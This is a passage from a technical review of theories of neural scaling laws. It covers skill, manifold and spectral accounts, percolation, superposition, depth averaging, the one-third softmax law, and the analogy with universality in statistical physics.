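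These estimates can't settle whether the manifold account is right. The theory needs about 12 dimensions, but it only sets a lower bound on α, so 15, 22 or 90 would also be compatible with it. A dimension of 7 would contradict it, since α would then have to be at least 0.57, but the estimate of 7 describes one passage, not the whole range of text. The method is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates them. A measurement of almost exactly 12, made with a method that works at that dimension, would be real support for the manifold account because it could easily have come out differently.

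Skill frequencies are harder to measure, because someone has to identify a skill before counting how often text requires it. Word frequencies could stand in for them. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* derives neural scaling from word frequencies, first through the growth of vocabulary and then through the growth of entropy in longer blocks of text. But word frequencies fall roughly as 1/k. If every word were one skill, α would be close to zero and the loss would hardly improve with scale. The skills, if they exist, must have a steeper distribution than words, and word counts alone aren't enough to determine that distribution.

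### Power laws from a spectrum

A third derivation assumes neither skills nor an explicit surface. It starts from a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, where training changes only the weights. Very wide neural networks behave this way in a certain limit, where training is equivalent to a classical method called kernel regression.

The covariance matrix of the features records how strongly each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors, called modes, are combinations of features that are uncorrelated with one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance of one mode. The eigenvalues in decreasing order make up the spectrum. Bahri and colleagues assume a power-law spectrum, λ_i = i^−(1+α), and a target function that gives every mode a random weight of the same typical size. A model that has fitted the first n modes misses the variance in the remaining ones:

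Σ_{i>n} i^−(1+α) ≈ n^−α/α

This sum has the same form as the one in the quantization model, with variance in place of frequency. A model with N parameters can fit about N modes, and D noise-free examples can determine about D weights, so α_N = α_D = α. The data exponent is α rather than the quantization model's α/(1+α) because every example carries some information about every mode, whereas most examples carry none about a rare skill.

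Bahri and colleagues also connect the spectrum to the manifold, finding that α is proportional to 1/d for a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface. Their experiments with images support the idea that the exponent comes mainly from the inputs. Merging the image classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but using different images or adding noise to the images changed them strongly.

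Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the spectra of real data approximately follow power laws over a few orders of magnitude, both for small colour photographs and for Wikipedia text converted to vectors. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers, so the spectrum has at most 3,072 modes, and no linear transformation can add any. But passing the photographs through one layer of ReLUs with random weights extended the power law.

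They then solved a model that trains only the output weights on top of random features. Its loss fell as a power law in either parameters or data and levelled off when the other became the limiting factor. Data with independent components of equal variance, whose spectrum has no power law, produced no scaling law. The random features never changed during training, so the researchers suggest that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws.

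### Does covariance alone explain the curve?

One could draw a stronger conclusion from these results, that the loss curve reflects only the covariance of the data. Natural data have power-law covariance spectra, which produce a power-law loss even with random features. The rival explanation, the dimension of the data manifold, also affects the loss through the spectrum. If that conclusion is right, artificial data with the covariance of natural language but no grammar or meaning should give the same loss curve, so the curve couldn't be a sign of whatever makes language models capable.

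It is right that a power law is not evidence that a network has learned useful features, since random features also produce one. But the claim that covariance determines the whole curve, including its exponent, has two problems.

The first is that the loss also depends on the target. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the error in each mode separately and found it proportional to the squared weight that the target gives that mode. Two tasks on the same images have the same input covariance, but the loss falls faster on the one that relies more on the leading modes. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, give a formula for this. If the eigenvalues fall as i^−b, their data exponent is

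α_D = 2s/(2s + 1/b)

where s measures how strongly the target favours the leading modes. (The paper prints the spectrum as i^−1/b, but its result requires i^−b.) With b = 2, the exponent is 0.67 for s = 0.5 and only 0.29 for s = 0.1. Maloney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the eigenvectors, which a more detailed theory may need. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) likewise stresses that, even in linear models, the exponents depend on details of both the dataset and the model.

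A defender could reply that in language modelling the target is itself text, so the correlations between tokens already cover it. The second problem is that pairwise correlations do not seem to be enough for language either. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the data exponent from two measured properties of a text:

- The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β. With D training tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations are of order D^−1/2, so a model can detect correlations only out to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
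- The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^−γ. A model that can use context only out to the detectable distance has an excess loss that falls as that distance to the power −γ.

Together these give α_D = γ/(2β). The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both values agree well with the loss curves of small transformers trained on the same text. β comes from pairwise correlations, but the entropy in γ depends on how all n + 1 tokens occur together, so two texts with identical pairwise correlations could have different exponents.

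The theory also assumes that the network quickly learns to use everything within the detectable distance. The researchers expect kernel methods and shallow networks to fail at this, which would put language outside the reach of models with fixed features. However, they estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, so the prediction is not fully independent of what it predicts, and they tested contexts of only up to a few tens of tokens.

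Barkeshli and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the one the covariance argument calls for. They recorded how often each token follows each other token in a large collection of web text, generated artificial text from those statistics, and trained two-layer transformers on it. The data exponent was 0.55, close to the value of about 0.5 for real text. The parameter exponent was 0.98, roughly twice its value for real text, but it fell to 0.55 when the transformers were trained on more structured text generated by a one-layer transformer.

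So neighbouring-token statistics roughly reproduced one exponent and missed the other by a factor of two. The artificial text kept the correlations between adjacent tokens but not the longer-range correlations of real text, so the mismatch isn't a decisive refutation. A cleaner test would be to train a model on text that matches language in its pairwise correlations at every distance and has no other structure.

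### Brill's percolation model

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three explanations of scaling. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines two of them, discrete skills and manifold approximation, in one model of data.

The model places every possible input on a high-dimensional grid. Different inputs require different functions, such as writing a sonnet or choosing a chess move. Two neighbouring inputs are linked if the same function serves both. Brill assumes that the format of the data is unrelated to its underlying structure, and so treats the links as random, each present with probability p. Each cluster of linked inputs is one skill.

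Percolation theory, the mathematics of random clusters, applies directly. For a grid of six or more dimensions, a good approximation is an endless tree, called a Bethe lattice, in which every site has z neighbours. Someone who arrives at a site from one neighbour has z − 1 ways onward, of which p(z − 1) are open on average. An infinite cluster can form only if this number reaches one, so the critical threshold is

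p_c = 1/(z − 1)

A 100-dimensional grid has z = 200, which puts the threshold at about 0.005. Below it all clusters are finite, and above it one infinite cluster dominates the data. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2). Each cluster is a fractal whose size grows as the fourth power of its radius, so its intrinsic dimension is 4. Brill calls this dimension D, but here it is d_f because D already stands for the amount of data.

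The cluster sizes determine the skill frequencies. The share of sites in clusters of size s or larger falls as s^(−1/2). Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this share, so the cluster's size is proportional to k^(−2). This is a Zipfian distribution with α = 1, whereas α is a free parameter in the quantization model.

This step has a gap. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as it, which falls as s^−3/2 with cluster size s. Size therefore falls with rank as k^−2/3, so slowly that the sum of the sizes diverges, and most of the data would sit in small clusters. The k^−2 law does hold if the dataset is built by picking sites at random and including the entire cluster around each one. So α = 1 depends on how the data were gathered as well as on percolation.

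Within a cluster the network still has to approximate a smooth function on a four-dimensional surface. With u training examples from the cluster, its error falls as u^(−c/d_f), where c is at least 2 for a piecewise-constant learner and at least 4 for a piecewise-linear one. Adding up all the clusters gives a loss with two terms:

L ≈ A·D^(−α/(1+α)) + B·D^(−c/d_f)

For large D the term with the smaller exponent dominates. If clusters are easy to fit, most of the loss comes from clusters the network hasn't met, and the curve follows the skill account. If they are hard to fit, most of it comes from poor approximation within known clusters, and the curve follows the manifold account. With α = 1, Brill's formulas become:

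| c/d_f | Loss, up to a constant | Exponent for large D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy to fit) | 2·D^(−1/2) − D^(−1) | 0.5, from the cluster sizes |
| 1/2 (borderline) | (1 + ½·ln D)·D^(−1/2) | approaches 0.5 slowly |
| 1/4 (hard to fit) | 2·D^(−1/4) − D^(−1/2) | 0.25, from the fit within clusters |

This is the exception to the invariance described in the previous section. When the single-skill curve falls more slowly than the aggregate otherwise would, the single-skill curve sets the exponent. In the borderline case, a straight line fitted around D = 10,000 would have a slope of about 0.41, which matches neither theory's exponent.

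For network size, the exponent is roughly the smaller of α and c/d_f. A piecewise-linear network has c = 4 and d_f = 4, so α and c/d_f are both 1 and the network is on the border between the accounts. Above the percolation threshold, the infinite cluster dominates and the model reduces to approximation on one manifold, whose dimension rises towards that of the whole grid. Nothing in the model forces p to be near the threshold. Brill argues that people choose datasets that are worth learning and possible to learn. Only memorization would be useful on data far below the threshold, while learning from data far above it would take far too many examples.

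Brill's toy experiments used 50 simulated datasets of 316 clusters each, with 300 to about 30 million sites per cluster. Target values followed a random walk along each cluster's branches. The learner estimated each value from the nearest training example, adjusted towards the average. The median loss matched the predicted curves for both model size and data.

These experiments are narrower than the theory. The learner was not a neural network, and it was given each point's cluster and exact distance to every other point in that cluster, although recognizing which skill applies may be much of the difficulty in real learning. The learner was also piecewise constant, so c/d_f was 1/2. This value is borderline for data scaling and falls in the manifold regime for model-size scaling, so the experiments never reached the regime where separate skills dominate. Brill built each dataset by growing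 clusters around randomly chosen sites, so the k^−2 distribution was part of the set-up.

The comparison with language models is loose too. The predicted data exponent is 0.5, against 0.28 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit and 0.37 in the 2024 refit. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if every parameter adds an independent degree of freedom, but about 0.39 if the degrees of freedom grow only with the network's width. The measured value is about 0.35. Brill leaves open which conversion is right, so the agreement between 0.39 and 0.35 is only weak evidence as yet.

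### Rivals or two descriptions?

The discrete and continuous accounts are mathematically closer than they look. According to Bordelon and colleagues, kernel regression learns its modes in order, starting with the largest eigenvalues. Their formula, rearranged, makes the error in mode i after D examples proportional to

w_i²·λ_i/(1 + u_i)²

where w_i is the target's weight on the mode. The factor left out is the same for every mode. With a power-law spectrum and no explicit regularization, u_i is proportional to (D/i)^(1+α), so how much of a mode remains unlearned depends only on its rank relative to the amount of data. This is a ranked list of things to learn, each with the single-skill curve 1/(1+u)². In the aggregate, a spectrum of modes is a list of skills that the model learns gradually.

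Smooth approximation can even produce distinct stages. Bordelon and colleagues considered inputs spread evenly over a sphere in a space of very high dimension d. With around d^m examples, a kernel learner has learned all patterns of degree below m, is partway through those of degree m, and has learned almost nothing about higher ones. For d = 100, linear patterns take roughly a hundred examples, quadratic ones ten thousand and cubic ones a million. The learner is only fitting a smooth function with fixed features, but an observer might mistake these stages for separate skills.

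The accounts differ in what they imply about individual predictions. A skill matters only for some inputs, so learning it should lower the loss on a particular set of tokens. A mode usually extends over the whole dataset, so fitting it changes predictions almost everywhere. The modes also depend on the features the model starts with, whereas a skill such as addition is supposed to be a property of the task. Calling modes "skills" therefore leaves the calculation of the mean loss unchanged but drops the claim that knowledge comes in separate pieces, each useful for particular inputs.

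Discrete skills and smooth approximation can coexist in Brill's model, because the clusters are separate but the network approximates a smooth function within each. The network also learns many clusters in parallel, whereas in the quantization model it learns skills one after another. Even a prediction that depends on a single cluster could therefore improve smoothly, so a smooth loss curve for one token would not rule out discrete skills in the data.

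## Power laws that arise without a power law in the data

In both the skill and spectral accounts, the loss curve's power law comes from a power law in the data. But transformers also produce power-law loss curves when the data contain no power law, so the curve alone is not good evidence of one in the data. Theorists have found general properties of neural networks that could produce these power laws.

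### Random walks on a random graph

Barkeshli and colleagues built a dataset with no power law in it. They took about 8,000 nodes and linked each pair with the same probability, which produced an Erdős–Rényi graph with about 53,000 links. A walker starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a neighbour, with every neighbour equally likely. The sequence of visited nodes serves as the text, and a two-layer transformer learns to predict the next node from up to 50 earlier ones.

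Nearly every node has about 13 neighbours, so the walk visits all nodes about equally often. Correlations along the walk decay exponentially with distance. The eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix follow a semicircle distribution.

The excess loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential fits had mean squared errors about 7 times larger than the power-law fits for parameters and 24 times larger for data. The paper's general figure for data, 50 to 100 times, is too high for this graph. A smaller graph of 1,000 nodes gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. When the researchers restored a power law to the data by using a graph in which a few nodes have very many links, the curves looked much the same and the fit for parameters was slightly worse.

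The task amounts to filling in a table of transition probabilities, so some power law in the dataset size D needs no special explanation. A program that counted transitions would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because its estimates would improve with more data, as an opinion poll's do with more respondents. The transformer's excess loss falls more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75, which Barkeshli and colleagues do not derive.

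One could apply the skill account to this result by treating each node's list of neighbours as one skill. These skills would have nearly equal frequencies, so averaging their learning curves would give back the single-skill curve. If the network learned every list in one jump after a fixed number of examples, the mean loss would therefore drop abruptly. The loss declines smoothly, which rules out that kind of learning. A smooth decline could not rule it out if the frequencies were Zipfian, because the jumps would then happen at different times.

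The experiment has limits. The results depended on a careful search over learning rates, and exponents fitted to scaling data generally shift with the range of sizes included. The researchers also suspect that the parameter law might disappear with the best possible training method for each network size, because small networks often fail to learn solutions they could represent. A power law might also form in the network's internal activations during training, in which case a spectral account could still be right about the learned features, though not about the data.

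### From adjacent tokens to real text

The adjacent-token text discussed in the previous section is one of a series that Barkeshli and colleagues used to move gradually towards real language. They generated the intermediate texts with small transformers trained on web text. A lower fitted loss floor roughly indicates more structure, since structure makes the next token easier to predict.

| Training text | Estimated floor (nats) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
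|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-token statistics only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Almost all the change in the parameter exponent comes at the first step. The last three values lie within the scatter of the fits, which have standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.13. The data exponent drifts downwards, but by little more than its scatter.

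The power law doesn't depend on a power law in the data, but both the data and the training method can change its exponent. On the same kind of web text, the parameter exponent was 0.35 instead of 0.50 when the network was trained with a standard scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates, longer passages, and larger batches. Inferring a property of English from either exponent would therefore require knowing how the network was trained.

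### Too many features for the width

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has proposed three mechanisms that would produce power laws for a wide range of data. One concerns a network's width m, the number of values in the vector that represents each token. Language models need to represent far more words and concepts than this vector has dimensions, so the directions they assign to different features overlap, which is called superposition.

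*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a small network trained to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and reconstruct it. Feature i is present with probability p_i. Adjusting how strongly training shrinks the weights controls whether the network gives separate directions to a few features or fits all of them into the m dimensions.

If the network keeps only the m most common features, its error is proportional to the total frequency of the features it leaves out. With Zipfian frequencies, that total falls as m^−α. This is the quantization model's formula, with the number of dimensions in place of the number of skills.

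If the network keeps every feature, the error comes from interference:

1. Each feature i has a direction w_i of length about one. When only feature j is present, reading out feature i picks up a false signal of size w_i·w_j.
2. The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to one, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/m.
3. Clever packing cannot do much better. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√m.
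4. The loss depends on the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m.

These steps do not use the frequencies p_i. In experiments with 10,240 features, strong superposition gave an exponent near 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power of rank. Without strong superposition, only power-law frequencies produced a clean power law.

This robustness has a limit. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small, and the remaining features, which are the rarest, interfere more. Their total frequency falls as (m²)^−α, or m^−2α. Liu and colleagues observed, but did not derive, that the measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2α. The 1/m law therefore holds up to about α = 0.5, and above that the exponent again depends on the data.

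The researchers fitted the losses of four open model families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla results imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies in text correspond to α near zero, which is well inside the robust range if tokens are the relevant features. The researchers also found that the squared overlaps between the models' output vectors fall roughly as 1/m, but this is weaker support because random vectors would show the same scaling. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so the fitted width exponent may include an effect of depth.

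### Averaging over similar layers

In a transformer each layer adds an update to a running vector, called the hidden state. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, considered what happens if many layers do roughly the same job, each with its own error. With ℓ layers, each supplies a share 1/ℓ of the total update. If the errors are independent, their sum grows only as √ℓ, so the error in the final state is

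(1/ℓ)·√ℓ = ℓ^−1/2

Near its minimum the loss grows as the square of this error, so the excess falls as 1/ℓ.

A network could instead use its depth ℓ to follow a smooth path in small steps, each with an error of order 1/ℓ². Independent errors of that size add up to √ℓ·ℓ^−2 = ℓ^−3/2, and the excess loss falls as ℓ^−3. The measured exponent might therefore seem to indicate how a network uses its layers.

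In toy experiments, a depth exponent near 1 could come from averaging or from unfinished training on a smooth path, so the exponent alone does not identify the mechanism. "Student" networks of 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a 128-layer "teacher". When every teacher layer had different random weights, the students' exponent was close to 1. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, which made the path smooth, the exponent rose to about 3, but only after long training. It was close to 1 earlier in training, and it stayed there when the target probabilities were sharply peaked, because those students had not finished learning.

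To choose between these mechanisms in language models, Liu and colleagues had to examine the models' internals. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers turned the hidden states of 99.6% of tokens by similar small angles. Across models, the average angle shrank roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, and successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which fits averaging better than a smooth path. A fit to about 200 Chinchilla data points gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, far from 3, but the fit had seven free parameters, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot exclude other mechanisms with the same signature.

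Averaging across layers does not require all layers to be interchangeable. When researchers traced how a larger Pythia model completes a sentence about the location of Seattle's Space Needle, they found one group of layers that retrieves information about the landmark and a later group that extracts the city. Extra depth could add layers to both groups, with averaging within each.

### Peaked predictions and the one-third law

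The remaining mechanism concerns training time. A language model scores every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores, or logits, into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. To give one token a probability near 1, training must make that token's logit much larger than the others, and it does this slowly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, analysed a one-layer network that learns to match the output probabilities of a fixed teacher. Its weights quickly turn to nearly the right directions. From then on the main change is in σ, the standard deviation of its logits, which has to grow towards the teacher's much larger value. They derived the resulting law with an expansion from statistical physics. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in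 Online Softmax Classification*, give a geometric version for the limiting case in which the correct answer is certain:

1. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest logits, divided by σ. The loss on that input is about ln(1 + e^−σΔ), which is negligible unless Δ is at most about 1/σ.
2. In varied data some inputs are near-ties. If ρ is the density of gaps close to zero, the mean loss is

L(σ) ≈ ρ·∫₀^∞ ln(1 + e^−σΔ) dΔ = ρπ²/(12σ)

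3. Gradient descent changes σ at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, so dσ/dτ ∝ 1/σ². Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far.
4. Integrating gives σ³ ∝ τ, so σ grows as τ^1/3 and the loss falls as τ^−1/3.

Halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. The derivation does not use the frequencies of words or skills, and the distribution of the data affects only ρ. When a model sees each token once at a constant learning rate, τ is proportional to both S and D, so α_S and α_D should both be 1/3.

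The power law holds only in an intermediate regime, where σ exceeds roughly √(2 ln n) for n possible outputs but remains well below the teacher's value. If the target probabilities are fairly flat, the loss falls more like an exponential. Within the regime, the exponent stayed the same when the inputs had power-law structure and when layers were added.

Liu and colleagues then examined checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. When they fitted a separate floor for each model, the loss exponents were close to 1/3, and the Pythia curves for different sizes coincided. The standard deviation of the output logits grew at about the predicted rate but then, contrary to the theory, stopped growing while the loss kept falling. The researchers suggested that the weights were still rotating towards better directions. Such rotation had produced the same exponent in a toy run, but they could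 not derive that exponent.

By September the group had a different explanation. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes, also uses softmax. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) showed in a toy model that a softmax anywhere in the network can slow the whole network to the one-third law if it has to become sharply peaked. In Pythia, logits in some attention components kept growing roughly as τ^1/3 late in training.

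They also trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's logits directly, which removes the output softmax from the loss. The output logits levelled off, but some attention logits kept growing and the loss still had a power-law tail with an exponent of one-third. So the output layer cannot be the only bottleneck. Only measurements of the logits could have prompted moving the proposed cause to another part of the network, because the predicted exponent stayed the same.

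### Does the data set the exponent?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the three mechanisms into one formula:

L = L∞ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

They argue that the exponents are fixed for current language models, which they compare to a universality class in physics, and that the data mostly change the coefficients. The number of parameters N is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, 1/m and 1/ℓ both fall as N^−1/3, and the exponent of 1/3 is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34. Their exponent can therefore be explained without assuming Zipfian skills or a 12-dimensional manifold.

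The formula fits several model families, though some of the fits constrain it only weakly. Liu and Gore concede that they can't infer much about width and depth from the Pythia models, which span too narrow a range of sizes. In the Farseer family, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so c_m and c_ℓ merge into a single coefficient that Farseer data cannot separate.

The opposing view is that exponents are chiefly a property of the data. Its best argument is that exponents change when the data change and the architecture doesn't. Random walks gave a data exponent of 0.75, far from one-third, and replacing real text with text generated from adjacent-token statistics doubled the parameter exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* used the measured statistics of two bodies of text to predict a different data exponent for each, and small transformers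 matched both predictions. In the spectral theory of Maloney and colleagues, the loss also stops following a power law and levels off where the power law in the data's spectrum ends. A mechanism with a fixed exponent can explain these differences only if it doesn't apply in some cases, and whether it applies depends partly on the data, such as how skewed the feature frequencies are.

In the attention paper, Liu and colleagues object that the analysis behind the language-statistics predictions ignores the irreducible loss. This objection is serious because failing to subtract that loss lowers the exponent. Liu and Gore also suggest that the data may set small exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 early on, while softmax may set an exponent of 1/3 once predictions become peaked.

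The second reply requires the D^−0.15 term to stop falling or disappear before the one-third law can take over. If the excess loss were the sum of that term and another falling as D^−1/3, the slower term would dominate late in training, and the curve would flatten instead of steepening.

Kühn and colleagues describe one way this could happen, using a task made of many sub-tasks with Zipfian frequencies, each learned at the one-third rate. In the notation used here, the total classification error falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of 1/3 and α/(1+α). For α below 0.5, the skill account's exponent is the smaller one, and it hides the one-third law. But a network with room for only the most common sub-tasks never learns the rest, whose errors become part of its floor, and its error above that floor falls as the one-third power. They suggest that Pythia's long training at fixed sizes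 may have been mostly refinement of this kind.

In the one-third fits, each Pythia model had its own fitted floor, which could contain a tail of rare skills that the model was too small to learn. The fits therefore don't rule out Zipfian skills in language, although a power law in the loss can arise without them. In Kühn and colleagues' model, the errors on each sub-task follow the one-third law at every frequency, even when the total error does not, so the law would be visible if common and rare sub-tasks were measured separately.

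## Universality in statistical physics and how far the argument carries over

Liu and Gore took the term "universality class" from the physics of phase transitions, where very different materials obey the same power laws and physicists can explain why their microscopic differences don't matter. If that explanation also covered neural networks, it would give a general reason why mechanisms can't be identified from loss curves, including mechanisms nobody has thought of yet. Parts of the explanation carry over, but the best-supported part resembles the central limit theorem more than the theory of phase transitions.

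### What a fluid and a magnet share

In a sealed vessel of water, liquid and vapour can exist side by side. As the temperature rises, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, and at the critical point (647 kelvin, at the right pressure) the difference between them vanishes. Just below that temperature T_c, the difference in density follows a power law:

ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour ∝ (T_c − T)^β

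A magnet likewise loses its magnetization as it warms towards its own critical temperature. In a uniaxial magnet, the atoms' magnetic moments, called spins, can point only up or down along one axis. The exponent β for this magnet is about 0.326, the same as the fluid's, so halving the distance to the critical temperature shrinks either quantity by about 20%. Yet the fluid's molecules move around and attract one another, while the spins sit on a fixed lattice.

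The density difference and the magnetization are order parameters, quantities that are zero on one side of a transition and non-zero on the other. In 1945, E. A. Guggenheim showed that eight fluids trace a single curve when density and temperature are plotted as fractions of their critical values (Batterman 2017, *Universality and RG Explanations*). Leo Kadanoff later proposed that all such transitions fall into a small number of classes, which depend on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. A two-dimensional magnetic film has β = 1/8, which puts it in a different class from a solid block.

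### How coarse-graining erases detail

The renormalization group explains these classes by describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. For a lattice of spins, each round has three steps:

1. Ignore some of the spins, for example every second one.
2. Shrink all lengths so that the thinned-out lattice has its original spacing.
3. Find the interaction strengths that would give a full lattice the statistics of the remaining spins.

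The interaction strengths change from round to round. If the effect of some detail of the forces halves whenever the scale doubles, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten doublings. Physicists call such a detail irrelevant. Relevant quantities, such as the distance from the critical temperature, grow as the scale increases. Two materials at their critical points that differ only in irrelevant details therefore approach the same fixed point. A fixed point is a set of interaction strengths that another round would leave unchanged. The exponent β depends only on how the relevant quantities grow near that point.

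This method works well at critical points because fluctuations there have no typical size. In a fluid, drops of liquid contain bubbles of vapour, which contain smaller drops, and so on almost down to the scale of molecules, so the fluid looks much the same at coarse and fine resolution.

Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, restated the idea in terms of evidence. They used Fisher information, which measures how precisely a given set of data can pin down a parameter. Coarse-graining preserves the information about relevant parameters and destroys the information about irrelevant ones. Their worked example is a particle that takes random steps while an observer records only every n-th position. For a path of fixed length and n = 100, their formula gives:

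| Property of a single step | Share of the information that remains |
|---|---|
| Mean (drift) | all of it |
| Variance | 1/100 |
| Skewness | 1/10,000 |
| Kurtosis (weight of the tails) | 1/1,000,000 |

The observer can still estimate the drift from the two ends of the path, but the skewness is not practically identifiable, because the observer would need ten thousand times as much data to estimate it as well as someone who saw every step.

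Observing a system coarsely loses information about its microscopic parameters, and observing it more finely recovers that information. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) studied a random walk with seven parameters, all equally easy to estimate from single steps. After many steps, only a few combinations remain easy to estimate. They found a similar pattern in a simulated 64-by-64 lattice of spins with 13 parameters, where only the temperature and the magnetic field stayed easy to measure as they discarded spins. They note that, likewise, nobody can infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a measurement of diffusion.

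### Batterman's argument and Franklin's objection

Batterman separates two easily confused questions: why a particular rainbow has its pattern of colours, and why rainbows in different showers share a pattern. Answering the first may require details about the raindrops in that shower. To answer the second, one has to show that the differences between showers do not affect the pattern, and even a complete description of every shower would not show this.

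The renormalization group explains why systems with different microscopic details can behave alike near a phase transition. Gradually changing the forces in a magnet, for instance by adding a coupling between second-nearest neighbours, changes some scale factors in the formula for the magnetization but leaves its form the same. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue more generally that a highly simplified model can explain the behaviour of real systems because the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant to it, not because the model shares features with them.

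Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, objects that converging paths in an abstract space of parameters explain nothing about fluids until someone shows that real fluids follow those paths. Franklin thinks the version of the renormalization group based on field theory does show this, despite some gaps. In the other version, physicists calculate exponents for one representative model per class and assume that the remaining members behave the same way.

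Franklin compares separate explanations of a shared exponent to different families' reasons for a shared custom. A traveller finds that in every house the youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. Each family gives a different reason, such as helping the child grow or keeping the child's head cool. Even if every reason were true, the shared custom would still look like a coincidence.

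Theories of neural scaling can similarly agree on an exponent because their parameters were chosen to fit it. Skill frequencies of k^−1.34 and a manifold of 11.8 dimensions both give an exponent of 0.34, but changing either number changes the exponent that theory predicts, and no known coarse-graining turns one theory into the other. The exponent still underdetermines the mechanism, but this is due to adjustable parameters rather than universality.

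### The argument applied to loss curves

The argument from physics to neural networks runs as follows:

1. If systems that differ in microscopic detail share an exponent, the exponent is insensitive to that detail.
2. Neural loss curves share exponents in this way.
3. A loss exponent therefore doesn't reveal the details of how a network learns.

Universality requires more than matching exponents, because two systems can have the same exponent by accident. Physicists rely on the exponent staying the same when a system's details change. Some neural models pass this test for some details. For example, the scaling exponent in the skill account stays the same when abrupt learning replaces gradual learning. But each detail has to be tested separately, because an exponent that doesn't depend on one detail may depend on another.

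The claim that networks share exponents is weaker than its counterpart in physics, where theory and experiment agree closely on exponents for many materials. In Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments, the parameter exponent ranged from about 0.35 to 1.03, depending on the data and the training method. Different fits to the same runs can also give different exponents. For Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the original fit gave a data exponent of 0.28 and the refit gave 0.37. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents of realistic networks from their data and architecture.

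Neural networks also lack agreed counterparts to the critical point and to coarse-graining. Magnetization stays at zero above the critical temperature, but excess loss only falls towards zero as a network grows, with no transition beyond which it stays there. Brill's percolation model does have a critical point, but it lies in the assumed structure of the data. It is also unclear what coarse-graining would mean for a network. Spins have neighbours and distances, but according to Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, the field lacks a precise notion of scale in data or models, let alone a standard one.

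Whether two datasets belong to the same class can depend on the quantity compared. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, examined the covariance matrices of several image datasets and of artificial data. In both, the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues followed the statistics of one well-known class of random matrices. Yet the researchers could tune the power law of the artificial data's eigenvalues, and adding noise to real images changed α from about 0.25 to −1, which is a flat spectrum. If the spectral account of scaling is right, two datasets can therefore belong to the same class by their spacings and still lead to different loss exponents.

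Machine-learning researchers also use "universality" to mean that different networks have similar internals. This is nearly the opposite of the physics sense, in which systems with different microscopic details behave alike on a large scale. Simon and colleagues survey evidence that networks with different architectures and training data develop similar internal representations, and that image generators of different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Such similarity would mean that studying one network's internals reveals something about many others. Simon and colleagues caution that nobody knows how widely the similarity holds, and that it depends on how similarity is measured.

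### Closer to the central limit theorem

The best neural example of irrelevant detail is the single-skill curve, whose shape affects only the height of the aggregate power law. That result is a theorem about sums, and its nearest relative is the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the total of many independent random steps has a bell-shaped distribution, whatever the distribution of a single step, provided its variance is finite. The two results have several things in common:

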